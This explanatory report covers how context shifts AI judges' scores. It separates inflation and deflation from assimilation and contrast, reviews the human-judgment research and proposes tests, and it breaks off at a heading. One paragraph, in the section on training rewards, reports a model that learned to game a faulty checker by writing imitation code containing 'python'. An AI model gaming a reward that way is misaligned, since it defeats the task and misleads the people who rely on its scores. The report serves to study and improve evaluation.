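# Telling inflation from deflation when context shifts an AI judge's scores

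## Four ways a context can move a judge's score

An AI judge is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, used to grade work. Given a piece of work and instructions for assessing it, the judge returns a score, a grade or a verdict such as "accept". Teachers have tried them on student essays, and companies use them to review code and moderate users' posts. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) note in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* that judges now also rank AI models on leaderboards and help decide which are ready for release, because they cost far less than human graders and in some settings come close to human preferences.

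A language model's prompt is everything it receives before it answers. *JudgeStealer* (2026), a paper on copying the abilities of AI judges, reports that a judge's prompt typically holds the user's question, one or more answers to it, the criteria and sometimes a reference answer. The target is the item being judged, and the context is anything else the judge sees, such as a sample of good work or its own previous verdict. To measure the effect of a context, an experimenter changes only the context and keeps the target word for word the same. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, began studying these effects while using a judge to evaluate a financial advisory assistant. When they added one sample answer worth 4 points to the prompt, the scores of other, unrelated answers unexpectedly shifted.

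### Scoring one item, comparing two

A judge can score one item at a time (pointwise judging) or pick the better of two (pairwise judging). If a context makes a judge score every answer one point higher, the shift shows in pointwise scores but not in pairwise choices, because the better answer in each pair is still better. "Too high" and "too low" are therefore useful only where the judge reports a level, whether as a number, a grade, or a yes or no.

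But comparison can also help judges pick the right answer. *PersEvalBench* (2026) tests whether judges can tell when an AI assistant appropriately uses what it knows about a user. It gave five judges 403 pairs of answers, each with one right and one faulty answer. When the judges scored each answer separately from 1 to 5, the right one scored higher in 63.0% of pairs and tied in 35.9%. When they saw the two side by side, they picked the right one 89.0% of the time.

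Coarse marks hide small differences between answers, and in any single run they also hide small effects of context. Averaging over many runs reveals these effects. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked three models to mark documents out of 10, to one decimal place. One of them, Claude Sonnet 5.5, gave just three marks (3.5, 4.5 and 5.8) in 76% of its replies. When a context raises such a judge's average by 0.2 points, the judge is giving the higher of its usual marks more often, not raising every mark by 0.2.

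### Where context comes from

The most common source of context is judging many items in one conversation, which uses fewer tokens (the word fragments by which AI companies bill) than opening a new conversation for each. The prompt then includes the earlier items and the judge's verdicts on them. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, asks how this affects the eleventh item when the judge has just said "no" to ten. Earlier scores can also enter the prompt when a system sends a draft back for revision until it passes, since the prompt for the second attempt may include a line with the first attempt's score. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested such lines, always with an earlier score below the pass mark, because drafts that pass are not sent back.

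Other context is included deliberately. Developers add worked examples, which are items with a score or verdict attached, to show the judge how to score. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, varied how many of the examples were marked "yes", while *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) inserted a good example, a bad one, one of each, or one from a different category of task. Source labels tell the judge who made the item. Popov used file names such as "Document_from_ChatGPT", while Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, told the judge only that an item was its own or another model's, without naming a model. The judge may also see a discussion that several AI agents had before one of them answered. Guerra and colleagues had judges rate the same final answer with and without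 the discussion.

Some of this material should affect the score. A discussion may help a judge understand an answer, and a worked example that never changed a score would waste tokens. So a shift is not necessarily a mistake, and it makes sense to check whether the score rose or fell before deciding whether to object.

### Up or down, toward or away

Two pairs of words describe direction, and they answer different questions.

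A score is inflated if it is above a neutral baseline and deflated if it is below, whatever the context was. The baseline is the score the same judge gives the same target under a condition meant to favour neither direction. The simplest such condition is judging the target alone, though what counts as neutral is a separate question. The baseline is specific to the judge and doesn't measure the item's true worth. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of AI essay graders, found two models that tracked human scores equally well but disagreed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 about the same essays. An inflated score from the harsher model could still be well below an ordinary score from the other.

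Assimilation is a shift of the score toward the value the context stands for, and contrast is a shift away from it. The terms come from research on human judgment, and Schwarz and Bless (2007), in *Mental Construal Processes*, define them by correlation. Assimilation occurs when a positive context makes an evaluation more positive or a negative context makes it more negative, and contrast is the reverse. Schwarz and Bless add that both are catch-all terms for the direction of an influence, which many processes can produce. So finding assimilation does not show that the judge copied an earlier score, and finding contrast does not show that it compared two items.

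This second pair of words applies only when the context stands for some value. A context is high if its value is better than the score the target gets when judged alone, and low if it is worse. An essay worth 7 is therefore a high context for an essay worth 6 and a low context for an essay worth 9. Some contexts have no such value. Popov found that files with a person's name in the file name scored higher on average than unlabelled ones, which is inflation. But the name "Sergey" doesn't correspond to any particular mark, so there is nothing for the score to move toward or away from.

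Suppose a judge gives an essay 6 out of 10 when scoring it on its own. The judge then scores the same essay right after a strong essay worth 9 and, in a separate run, right after a weak one worth 3. The score can go up or down in each context, which makes four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | The essay's score | Name |
|---|---|---|
| High context, score up | from 6 to 7 after the strong essay | inflation by assimilation |
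| High context, score down | from 6 to 5 after the strong essay | deflation by contrast |
| Low context, score down | from 6 to 5 after the weak essay | deflation by assimilation |
| Low context, score up | from 6 to 7 after the weak essay | inflation by contrast |

Inflation and assimilation are easy to confuse because a judge that moves toward its context after a strong essay also raises the next essay's score. After a weak essay, the same movement lowers the score. When Kapetanovic and colleagues put low earlier scores into their prompts, most of the models they tested gave lower scores, which is both deflation and assimilation.

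Human examiners show both kinds of contrast. In *Relatively speaking*, Yeates, Cardell and colleagues (2015) showed 61 clinicians videos of first-year doctors at work. A good performance got a mean rating of 4.36 with nothing before it and 5.01 after a poor one. A borderline performance got 3.55 with nothing before it and 2.96 after a good one. Both ratings moved away from the performance the clinicians had just watched, so the poor one inflated the score that followed and the good one deflated it.

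### When both contexts push the same way

The table covers one context at a time. An experiment that uses both can produce a fifth case, in which the score rises after both the strong and the weak essay, or falls after both. One shift is then assimilation and the other is contrast, so neither term describes the whole result.

Kravitz and Balzer (1992), in *Context effects in performance appraisal*, ran into this with 123 undergraduates who rated a videotaped lecture of average quality. Some had first rated two good lectures, some two poor ones, and some none. The analysis then standard in the field implied contrast. Two alternative designs gave a different picture, with assimilation to the good lectures and contrast from the poor ones, which means that both contexts had pushed the rating up. (Kravitz and Balzer also report problems with the good-lecture condition, so the upward shift there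 is the less secure of the two.)

Four quantities describe how the contexts shift the score. The high shift, H, is the mean score under the high context minus the neutral baseline, and the low shift, L, is the mean score under the low context minus the same baseline. Both can be negative. The common shift, C = (H + L)/2, measures the part of the change that both contexts share. The directional shift, S = (H − L)/2, is positive for net assimilation and negative for net contrast.

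Suppose the essay has a baseline score of 6, and scores 7.5 after the strong essay and 6.5 after the weak one. Then H = +1.5 and L = +0.5, which gives C = +1.0 and S = +0.5. Following another essay raises the score by one point on average, and the quality of that other essay moves it half a point up or down from there. The high shift is C + S, and the low shift is C − S. Someone without the baseline would see only 7.5 and 6.5, report assimilation, and miss the one-point inflation.

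The split is arithmetic and does not identify two separate causes. If the strong essay had raised the score by one point and the weak essay had done nothing, C and S would both be +0.5, even though only one context had an effect. H and L therefore need to be reported alongside C and S.

A shift common to both context conditions can come from anything they both contain and the baseline lacks. Length may be one cause. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), the leniency rate fell from 81.3% with a basic prompt to 52.4% with a long, detailed one. But extra material does not always make a judge stricter. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), asking for verdicts on several criteria in one call made the smaller of two judges more permissive. The mere presence of a history may also be enough to shift scores. In *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*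 (2026), Zhou, Wang and colleagues had a model grade student reports in one running chat, first in alphabetical order and then in reverse. Both sets of grades differed from those the model gave to each report separately, but they did not differ detectably from each other.

### What each direction costs

Scores that are too high cause different problems from scores that are too low, and which error is worse depends on how the scores are used.

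Leaderboards usually report the share of a model's answers that the judge marks as correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. A model that is right half the time scores 60%, because the judge accepts 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. A model that is right 90% of the time scores 84%. The judge overstates the weak model's accuracy and understates the strong one's, so a true gap of 40 points shrinks to 24. Wrong acceptances help weak models most because they have more wrong answers, while wrong rejections mainly hurt strong models. A context that makes the judge more likely to accept answers therefore does not raise every model's score by the same amount.

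If a content filter removes every comment that scores below a cut-off for acceptability, inflation lets harmful comments through and deflation removes harmless ones. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models as moderators, found models at both extremes without any manipulation of context. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless content and missed 8% of harmful content, while OLMo-2-7B raised few false alarms but missed 54% of harmful content. The effect of a shift also depends on the original score, since half a point can change the decision on a comment just beside the cut-off but not on one far from it.

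The third use is as a reward in training. A model writes several answers to a question, a judge or an automatic checker scores them, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more frequent. One widely used method subtracts the group's average from each score, so scores of 5, 7 and 9 have the same effect as scores of 4, 6 and 8. Inflation that is equal for every answer in the group therefore has no effect, but inflation that depends on what an answer contains still affects training. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of faulty rewards, Gupta and Joshi (2026) conclude that the wrongly high rewards a model can learn to trigger are the dangerous ones.

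In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) introduced both kinds of error into a checker for arithmetic problems. When the checker wrongly rejected correct answers in a certain format, the model learned to avoid that format and reached similar final performance, but later. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model learned to write imitation computer code with an arbitrary number as its output. It eventually solved 0.6% of the problems, compared with 85.6% with an accurate checker.

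## When context pulls human judgments closer and when it pushes them away

Bless and Schwarz (2010), in *Mental Construal and the Emergence of Assimilation and Contrast Effects*, trace the word "contrast" to 1866, when Hermann von Helmholtz was investigating distortions of perception. Psychologists have since proposed several explanations of why some contexts pull judgments closer and others push them away. Some psychologists think it depends on the distance between context and target, and others on whether people put the two in the same category. Still others think contrast occurs when people try to undo an influence they have noticed. These explanations predict different results for some experiments, and the evidence for several of them is weaker than it looked in 2010.

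### Near and far anchors

Sherif, Taub and Hovland (1958), in *Assimilation and contrast effects of anchoring stimuli on judgments*, directly tested how an anchor's distance from the items being judged affects the judgments. Six students at the University of Oklahoma lifted six weights of 55 to 141 grams, hidden behind a board, and rated each from 1 (lightest) to 6 (heaviest). In one session they lifted the weights singly, which gave a baseline. In nine other sessions they lifted an extra weight, the anchor, before each judgment, and the experimenters told them to call the anchor 6. The anchors ranged from 141 grams, the same as the heaviest weight in the series, to 347 grams. Each student made 300 judgments per session.

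The 141-gram anchor moved judgments up the scale, toward the anchor. More distant anchors moved them down and squeezed them into a narrower part of the scale. The high shift H was therefore positive for a near anchor and negative for a far one, and all six students showed this pattern with little variation. In two smaller experiments, on seven people in all, an anchor at or just below the lightest weight drew judgments down, while a much lighter one pushed them up.

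Part of the contrast may come from the instruction. A student who has to call 347 grams a 6 must give lower numbers to everything lighter, even if 141 grams feels as heavy as before. In *Assimilation and contrast as range-frequency effects of anchors*, Parducci, Perrett and Marsh (1969) explained both shifts by how people spread a scale's categories over the things they judge.

Sherif and Hovland applied the idea of distance to opinions in *Social Judgment* (1961), which gave social judgment theory its name. The anchor in this theory is a person's own position, with a range of acceptable views around it. People judge a statement near that range to be closer to their own view than it is, and a statement far outside it to be further away than it is. Distance should affect persuasion in the same way. In an example from the 1958 paper, someone who expects peaceful atomic power in 5 years might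 move to 6 or 7 on hearing that experts expect at least 10. A message too far from the person's view may only harden that view.

Neither version specifies where attraction turns into repulsion. Sherif and colleagues expected the turning point to depend on the spread of the weights as well as on the anchor, so a series from 400 to 800 grams would have a different turning point from one between 500 and 700 grams. Unless researchers locate the turning point independently, they can fit the theory to a shift in either direction.

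### Moderate and extreme examples

Herr, Sherman and Fazio (1983) found a similar reversal when the context wasn't numerical. They used priming, bringing an idea to mind in one task and measuring its effect in another that seems unrelated. People first saw the names of animals of a certain size and then judged the size of animals that do not exist. Moderately large or small examples pulled the judgments toward them, but extreme examples pushed them away, so people judged the invented animals larger after seeing extremely small animals than after seeing extremely large ones. *Consequences of Priming* (1986), a follow-up by Herr, reports the same pattern for judgments of a person's hostility.

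Herr proposes that people compare the target's features with those of the examples. If enough features match, people put the target in the same category as the examples and judge it to be more like them; otherwise, they use the examples as a standard to measure it against. Distance matters only because it affects whether the target seems to belong in the category.

An experiment by Hilton and von Hippel (1990), described in *Constructing reality and its alternatives* (Schwarz and Bless, 1991), separates the effect of belonging from the effect of distance. People read about a set of behaviours, most of which created a clear expectation, plus some ambiguous ones. They judged the ambiguous behaviours to be like the rest when all the behaviours supposedly came from one individual, but unlike the rest when they supposedly came from a random group of people whose names began with letters from the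 same half of the alphabet. The behaviours were equally far apart in both conditions, so distance alone cannot explain the difference.

### The inclusion/exclusion model

Schwarz and Bless built a general model around this kind of sorting. They argue that people need a mental picture of the target and a standard to compare it with before they can evaluate anything, and that they build both on the spot from whatever comes to mind most easily. Information that goes into the picture of the target produces assimilation, because a good feature makes the target look better and a bad one makes it look worse. Information that goes into the standard produces contrast, because the target looks worse beside something good and better beside something bad.

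Their best-known experiment used the Barschel affair, a West German political scandal. Participants rated politicians' trustworthiness from 1 to 11, either before or after naming politicians involved in the scandal. Compared with participants who gave their ratings first, those who thought about the scandal first rated politicians in general lower (3.4 rather than 5.0). But they gave three named politicians who had no part in the affair a higher average rating (5.6 rather than 4.9). A disgraced politician is one of the "politicians in general", so thinking of him lowers the rating of that group. When people judge a different individual, he instead serves as a standard of comparison that makes that individual seem more trustworthy.

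In this report's notation, the same low context gave a low shift L of −1.6 for the group and +0.7 for the individuals. Neither number is precise, because each condition had only eight people. Bless and Schwarz use the same reasoning to explain why Americans distrust Congress but trust their own representative.

#### Two routes to contrast

A larger experiment, with 19 to 25 people per condition, used a popular politician instead. Richard von Weizsäcker was the German president and a long-standing member of the Christian Democratic Party, but his office kept him out of party politics. Some participants answered which party he belonged to, some answered which office set him apart from party politics, and some answered no question about him. They then rated one party's politicians from 1 to 11.

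| Question about Weizsäcker | Rating of Christian Democrats | Rating of Social Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Which party he belonged to | 6.5 | 6.3 |
| None | 5.2 | 6.3 |
| Which office he held | 3.4 | 6.2 |

Both questions made people think of Weizsäcker, whom they admired, yet one inflated his party's rating by 1.3 points and the other deflated it by 1.8. The right-hand column shows that the Social Democrats' ratings hardly moved, although they should have fallen too if he had become a standard of comparison. Schwarz and Bless therefore conclude that the office question deflated the Christian Democrats' rating by removing him from people's picture of the party, which made it less attractive. This effect, which they call subtraction, affects only the target that loses the information, whereas a new standard affects every target compared with it.

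Subtraction cannot explain the scandal experiment, because the disgraced politicians were never part of anyone's picture of the three named ones. In their 2007 chapter, Schwarz and Bless expect subtraction to be rare, because it needs a feature that people normally associate with the target and something that both draws attention to that feature and rules it out. They also suggest, though it is untested, that taking a villain out of the standard would raise the standard and make everyone else look worse. This would be assimilation without any change in the picture of the target.

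Thinking of an extreme example is not enough to make it a standard of comparison. In another experiment, people rated how "typically German" wine, coffee and milk are on a nine-point scale. Those who had just estimated how often Germans drink vodka gave an average rating of 5.4, compared with 4.4 for those who had estimated how often Germans drink beer. Estimating the calories in a glass of either drink made little difference, with averages of 4.4 after vodka and 4.5 after beer. Only the question about drinking habits had led people to consider how typically German vodka and beer are, which was the dimension on which they then rated the other drinks.

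#### What decides where information goes

Schwarz and Bless assume that people include whatever comes to mind unless they have a reason to exclude it. One reason is that the information seems to have come to mind because of an irrelevant influence, such as an earlier task. Another is that it does not seem to describe the target. People may also leave out information they have already given in the same conversation, to avoid repeating themselves.

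Whether information seems to describe the target depends partly on where people draw a boundary. Strack, Schwarz and Gschneidinger (1985) had participants recall good or bad events and then report their present happiness and satisfaction on an 11-point scale. Recent good events led to higher reports than recent bad ones (8.9 against 7.1). For events from years earlier, the order was reversed (7.5 against 8.5). A later study showed that the boundary could matter even when the time period stayed the same. First-year students recalled events from the previous two years, which normally pulled their reports toward those events (assimilation). When the instructions added "that is, before you came to the university", the reports moved away from the events instead (contrast).

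How items are presented also matters. Wedell, Parducci and Geiselman (1987) showed people faces either one after another or in pairs. A face in a sequence seemed more attractive when the other faces were less attractive, but a face in a pair seemed less attractive when the one beside it was unattractive.

All these manipulations leave a problem for the model, because a researcher who sees assimilation can always say afterwards that people must have included the context. Bless and Wänke (2000) avoided this by controlling how people categorised the context. They gave everyone the same list of moderately typical television programmes and asked some people to pick two that were "typically favorable" and others to pick two that were "atypically favorable". Both groups picked the same two programmes. Compared with the corresponding choices of unfavourable programmes, calling them typical raised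 ratings of television in general, and calling them atypical lowered those ratings. Similarly, Wänke, Bless and Schwarz (1999) found that people rated a wine higher when a question had grouped it with lobster than with cigarettes, and ratings without either question fell in between.

*Assimilation and Contrast Effects in Part-Whole Question Sequences* (Schwarz, Strack and Mai, 1991) gives the conversational reason for excluding information. The researchers asked German adults how satisfied they were with their marriage and with life as a whole. The answers correlated at .32 when the life question came first and at .67 when the marriage question came first, as if people had then included their marriage in their judgment of life. When the marriage question came first but an introduction had announced both questions together, the correlation fell to .18, as if people took the life question to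 mean everything apart from marriage.

#### What sets the size of the shift

In this model, the size of a shift depends on how extreme the contextual information is and how much other information people are using. Thinking of three disgraced politicians should lower people's judgments of politicians in general more than thinking of one, and thinking of one should lower them less if people also think of several honest politicians. The same rule applies to a standard of comparison, except that the other information in the standard dilutes the effect. Bless and colleagues (2000) found that as more trustworthy politicians came to mind, a disgraced one lowered judgments of the group less and raised judgments of other individual politicians less.

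If the context is no more extreme than what people already have in mind, it should not shift their judgments. The absence of a shift is therefore compatible with inclusion, and experimenters need to choose contexts that differ clearly from the target before they conclude that people ignored the context.

### Correcting for a noticed influence

Martin's set/reset model (1986) explains contrast differently. People normally let a primed idea influence their impression of a target. If they realise that the idea came from somewhere else, they try to remove its influence. But they cannot easily tell their reaction to the prime from their reaction to the target, so they may remove some of their reaction to the target too. Someone primed with "adventurous" would then judge a daring sailor to be less adventurous than someone who had never seen the word would.

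Strack, Schwarz and colleagues (1993), in *Awareness of the influence as a determinant of assimilation versus contrast*, tested whether noticing an influence changes its effect on judgment. In the study, 83 students learned words that primed either favourable or unfavourable traits, then judged a person whose behaviour had both good and bad implications. Half were reminded of the earlier task before making the judgment. Judgments moved away from the primed traits among students who were reminded and toward them among the rest.

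If correction takes effort, distraction should prevent it. Martin, Seta and Crelia (1990) reported three experiments in which attentive people showed contrast and distracted or unmotivated people showed assimilation. But Schwarz and Bless point out that these experiments compared positive primes with negative ones and had no group without primes. This comparison gives the sign of the directional shift S but not H and L, so the attentive group might have overcorrected for only one kind of prime, or for both.

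Wegener and Petty (1995, 1997) proposed that people correct their judgments according to their own theory of how the context has biased them. Bless and Schwarz give the example of someone who has just rated the weather in Hawaii and is about to give the Midwest a 3. Suspecting that Hawaii has made the Midwest look bad, the person changes the rating to 5. This correction moves the score toward Hawaii's, so overcorrection would produce assimilation. In Martin's model, correction removes an idea that has influenced the impression, and overcorrection produces contrast instead.

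Bless and Schwarz argue that people who notice a context correct for its influence only if they consider that influence unwanted. Priming experiments present their two tasks as unrelated, which implies that the first should not affect the second. But in ordinary conversation people are supposed to take earlier remarks into account, so noticing those remarks is no reason to correct for them.

There is also evidence that contrast does not need deliberate correction. Winkielman, Coleman and Schwarz (1994) observed it with primes too brief for people to notice. Nearly all earlier work on contrast had relied on what people said explicitly, so Scherer and Lambert, in *Contrast Effects in Priming Paradigms*, ran six experiments on the possible role of automatic processes.

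### Looking for similarities or differences

In Thomas Mussweiler's account, people who ask how two things are alike find shared features and their judgment moves toward the comparison, while people who ask how the two differ find differences and their judgment moves away. Mussweiler, Rüter and Epstude (2004) had people compare themselves with someone else. Those who searched for similarities then judged themselves more like the other person, and those who searched for differences judged themselves less like them.

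The account grew out of the selective-accessibility model, which Strack and Mussweiler (1997) developed for numerical anchoring, in which a number pulls a later estimate toward it. Brewer and Chapman (2003), in *Contrast Effects in Judgments of Health Hazards*, note that this model focuses on whether the knowledge a comparison brings to mind is relevant to the judgment. The set/reset model and models based on a standard of comparison focus on categories and offer less guidance on when a context will have any effect.

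Similarity testing is partly compatible with the inclusion/exclusion model. Bless and Schwarz treat a search for similarities as one way to get the same features into both the picture of the target and the standard. The two accounts differ more in what an experimenter would change. Following Mussweiler, an experimenter would change the question people ask about two items, while following Schwarz and Bless, they would change anything that makes one item seem part of the other.

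### Experiments that could separate the accounts

Ratings of other targets can help show whether context has set a new standard or led to subtraction or overcorrection. If a brilliant essay raises the standard, every essay that follows should score lower. If people have only removed something from their impression of one essay, the other essays' scores should stay the same. The Weizsäcker result fits removal and the scandal result fits a new standard, so one experiment of each kind supports the distinction.

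Another test of whether people are resetting their impression or using a standard of comparison is to have them judge clearly described targets. In Martin's model, people who reset their impression reinterpret what they have read, which can change a judgment only when the target allows more than one interpretation. A standard of comparison should affect clear targets as well as ambiguous ones. Schwarz and Bless proposed this test in their original chapter but knew of no data that settled the question.

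The accounts also disagree about how people judge when they have little time or attention. Schwarz and Bless, like Martin, expect assimilation, because excluding information takes an extra step. Researchers who study weights, brightness and other simple sensations have tended to regard contrast as the normal result. Bless and Schwarz reply that these researchers nearly always ask about one object in the context of another, where their own model also predicts contrast. Under that model, a question about the average weight of the whole set should produce assimilation.

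### A recent test with carbon footprints

In *Carbon footprint judgments in context*, Skog, Marsh and Sörqvist (2026) tested assimilation against contrast in three online experiments. Participants saw a black frame containing pictures of houses and had eight seconds to estimate the houses' combined carbon footprint from 1 (very low) to 9 (very high). A green label meant a low footprint, yellow a high one and grey an unspecified one. The frame held 18 green houses, 18 yellow houses, or 18 of each. More houses surrounded the frame, and participants were told that these belonged to the same town but that they should estimate the footprint of only the houses inside the frame.

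In the second experiment, with 59 people, estimates were higher when the surrounding houses were yellow than when they were green. The third, also with 59 people in the analysis, repeated this result and varied the connection between the houses inside and outside the frame, which shared a power source in one half of the experiment and had separate ones in the other. Separate sources weakened the assimilation (p = .038 for the difference) but did not turn it into contrast. This fits the prediction that a common category strengthens assimilation, but it does not support the idea that weakening the connection is enough to produce contrast.

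The main comparison in both experiments, between yellow and green surroundings, shows that S was positive but not how much each colour moved the estimates from what they would have been with no surrounding houses. Both experiments included trials without surroundings, which could supply that baseline.

The first experiment is harder to interpret. The surrounding houses were all grey, and their number ranged from 0 to 288. Estimates rose as the number grew, which Skog and colleagues regard as assimilation through averaging. But 37 of the 57 people in the analysis thought that a grey house had about the average footprint of a green and a yellow one. Averaging in grey houses should therefore raise estimates for green targets and lower them for yellow ones, yet the rise did not detectably differ between the two. That looks more like inflation from having more houses in view, whatever their value.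 The second experiment mixed trials using grey houses with trials using coloured ones, and the rise did not reappear for the grey houses.

In Skog and colleagues' second experiment, the gap between yellow and green surroundings widened for 25 people as the number of houses grew, narrowed for 27, and stayed the same for 7. Skog and colleagues suggest that people may differ in how they use context, though random variation could produce a similar split. None of the three experiments was preregistered, and both the eight-second limit and the mention of a shared town may have favoured assimilation.

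### How much of the evidence holds up

Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist, was one of the most productive researchers on assimilation and contrast. He co-edited the standard collection, *Assimilation and Contrast in Social Psychology* (2007), which includes the chapter by Schwarz and Bless. In 2011 it emerged that he had been inventing data, and journals later retracted more than fifty of his papers.

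Reviews published before then cite Stapel's work throughout. In the 2007 chapter, Schwarz and Bless cite him for the finding that cooperation leads people to assimilate to others while competition leads to contrast. They also cite him as evidence that a person's frame of mind decides whether they use an example to interpret a target or as a comparison for it. Bless and Schwarz describe an American version of the Weizsäcker experiment, about Colin Powell and the Republican Party, that Stapel published with Schwarz. Not every paper with his name on it is fraudulent, but readers cannot easily tell which results are sound, so it is safest to use none of them. The scandal, Weizsäcker, television and wine experiments do not depend on his work.

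Honest studies have also been questioned. Srull and Wyer (1979) had people unscramble sentences and then read about a man named Donald whose behaviour was open to interpretation. People who had unscrambled mostly sentences about hostile acts rated him about 3 points more hostile, on a 0-to-10 scale, than those who had unscrambled mostly neutral ones. The experiment divided 96 people among 24 conditions, and its published statistics may contain an error. It still became a foundation for the claim that people's judgments move toward whatever is on their minds.

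McCarthy, Skowronski and colleagues (2018), in *Registered Replication Report on Srull and Wyer (1979)*, repeated the central comparison in 26 laboratories with 7,373 people, and included 5,610 of them in the main analysis. They renamed the man Ronald, in case "Donald" made people think of Donald Trump. Hostile sentences raised his hostility rating by 0.08 points (95% confidence interval 0.004 to 0.16). Ratings of separate ambiguous acts fell by 0.08 points, with an interval that included zero. An earlier meta-analysis had put the average effect of priming on judgments of people at 0.35 standard deviations. McCarthy and colleagues tested only one priming procedure, but the effect they found is too small to be of much practical use.

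The marriage-question result did not replicate either. *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018) repeated 28 psychological findings with large international samples. Schwarz and colleagues had found a question-order effect of 0.48, measured as a difference between transformed correlations. In the replication it was −0.07, slightly in the opposite direction. The project also found that an incidental number, the 97 or 17 in a new phone's name, had almost no effect on estimates of where the phone would sell.

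These failures most damage the claim that inclusion is automatic and hard to avoid, because much of its support came from priming and question order. They also weaken the correction accounts, since people cannot overcorrect for an influence that barely exists. The experiments by Martin and by Strack and colleagues used related methods and small samples, so they need similarly large replications before anyone relies on their results.

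The evidence that context affects judgments at all is stronger. The reversal with distance in lifted weights appeared in every student across thousands of judgments, although the instruction about the number 6 may explain part of it. Skog and colleagues found assimilation twice with the same basic design. The clinicians studied by Yeates and colleagues showed contrast while doing something close to their ordinary work. In all these studies, people could plainly see the context, and it bore on the dimension they were judging. The inclusion/exclusion model gives a reasonable account of why the direction varies, but its most direct tests come mainly from the researchers who proposed it and their collaborators, often with small groups, so its predictions are better treated as hypotheses than as established rules.

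### Predictions to try on AI judges

Several of these predictions concern only the inputs to a judgment and the resulting score, so researchers can test them on AI judges without assuming that a language model has memories, categories or motives like a person's. If a judge's scores shift as human ratings do, the cause may still differ, because the model might have learned the pattern from human writing or produce it in some unrelated way.

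Distance is the simplest factor to test. An experimenter can place the target after essays that are slightly better, much better, slightly worse and much worse, and compare each score with the baseline. The results from lifted weights suggest that H will be positive after the slightly better essay and negative after the much better one, and that L will be negative after the slightly worse essay and positive after the much worse one. An experimenter who tests only one distance could find either assimilation or contrast and mistake it for a general rule.

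The scandal experiment could also be adapted by having an AI judge read one terrible answer from a chatbot, then rate either that chatbot as a whole or a single answer from a different chatbot. The inclusion/exclusion model predicts a lower score for the first chatbot and a higher one for the other chatbot's answer. A related test would keep two essays the same and tell the judge either that one student wrote both or that two students did. A shared author should strengthen assimilation, though the carbon experiments suggest that separate authors may weaken it without reversing it.

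Adding more ordinary essays to the context should shrink the effect of one extreme essay, whether it raises or lowers scores. If a very good essay has raised the judge's standard, scores should fall for several later essays, including clear and straightforward ones.

Predictions about effort are harder to carry over from people to models. Distracting a person reduces the attention available for a task, but adding irrelevant text to a prompt or cutting short a model's written reasoning may have a different effect. A model also may not correct for an earlier score, even if its output acknowledges that score.

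A warning is easier to manipulate. The experimenter can tell the judge that the earlier score is irrelevant and see whether assimilation disappears or turns into contrast, as the correction accounts predict. The baseline prompt should contain a comparable warning. Otherwise, a judge that scores more strictly after any warning could seem to be correcting for a high earlier score.

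## What a single bias ratio cannot show

Suppose an AI judge scores a set of essays from 1 to 10, once with a strong essay worth 9 earlier in the prompt and once with a weak essay worth 1. The mean score is 6 after the strong essay and 4 after the weak one. The bias ratio is 6/4, or 1.5, but this doesn't show that context inflates scores by half. The ratio would be the same if the strong essay had raised the scores, if the weak one had lowered them, or if both had shifted them in the same direction.

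### Two scores and three unknowns

Let X be the mean score under the high context, Y the mean score under the low context, and B the neutral baseline. By the definitions of the high and low shifts, X = B + H and Y = B + L. Subtracting one equation from the other removes the baseline:

X − Y = H − L = 2S

In the example, S is therefore +1, which means net assimilation. Averaging the two equations gives:

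(X + Y)/2 = B + C

So the baseline and the common shift add up to 5, but the two scores fit any split of that 5. Scoring more essays would not help, because it would only measure X and Y more precisely.

| Baseline | H | L | C | S | What the contexts did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +3 | +1 | +2 | +1 | Both inflated the scores |
| 4 | +2 | 0 | +1 | +1 | Pure inflation, by the strong essay alone |
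| 5 | +1 | −1 | 0 | +1 | Equal pulls toward each essay |
| 6 | 0 | −2 | −1 | +1 | Pure deflation, by the weak essay alone |
| 7 | −1 | −3 | −2 | +1 | Both deflated the scores |

Reading the ratio of 1.5 as inflation and making the judge stricter would be right if the baseline is 3. If the baseline is 7, the judge is already too strict in both contexts, and making it stricter increases the error. The contrast in the top and bottom rows also doesn't show in S, because a larger assimilation in the other context outweighs it.

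Even a rough baseline rules out most of the possibilities in the table. If the baseline is below 4, both contexts inflated the scores. If it is above 6, both deflated them. If it is in between, one context inflated the scores and the other deflated them.

An experiment with a baseline but only one context cannot separate C from S. Kapetanovic and colleagues compared prompts containing a low earlier score with prompts containing none, which gives L and its sign. But L equals C − S, so a one-point fall could be a pull toward the low score (S = 1, C = 0) or the effect that any earlier score would have had (C = −1, S = 0). They narrowed this down with a third prompt that presented the item as a revision without giving a score. However, the prompt with the score also contained other extra fields, so they are cautious about attributing the difference to the score. Adding a prompt with a high earlier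 score would separate the two explanations.

Opposite contexts sometimes shift results in the same direction. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) tested models on finding the errors in a passage, with or without a stated number of errors in the prompt. For GPT-5.4, understating and overstating the number both shifted the result in the same direction, compared with giving no number. The shifts were 2.54 and 1.70 times the standard deviation of the differences between passages, and the correct number produced a similar shift of 2.32.

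A ratio depends on where the scale starts. Means of 6 and 4 on a scale of 1 to 10 give a ratio of 1.5, but the same opinions on a scale of 0 to 9 would give means of 5 and 3, and a ratio of 1.67. Different results can also share a ratio. On the 1 to 10 scale, means of 9 and 6 also give 1.5, although S is then 1.5 rather than 1. The difference between the two means avoids both problems and takes no extra work.

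### Measures that drop the sign

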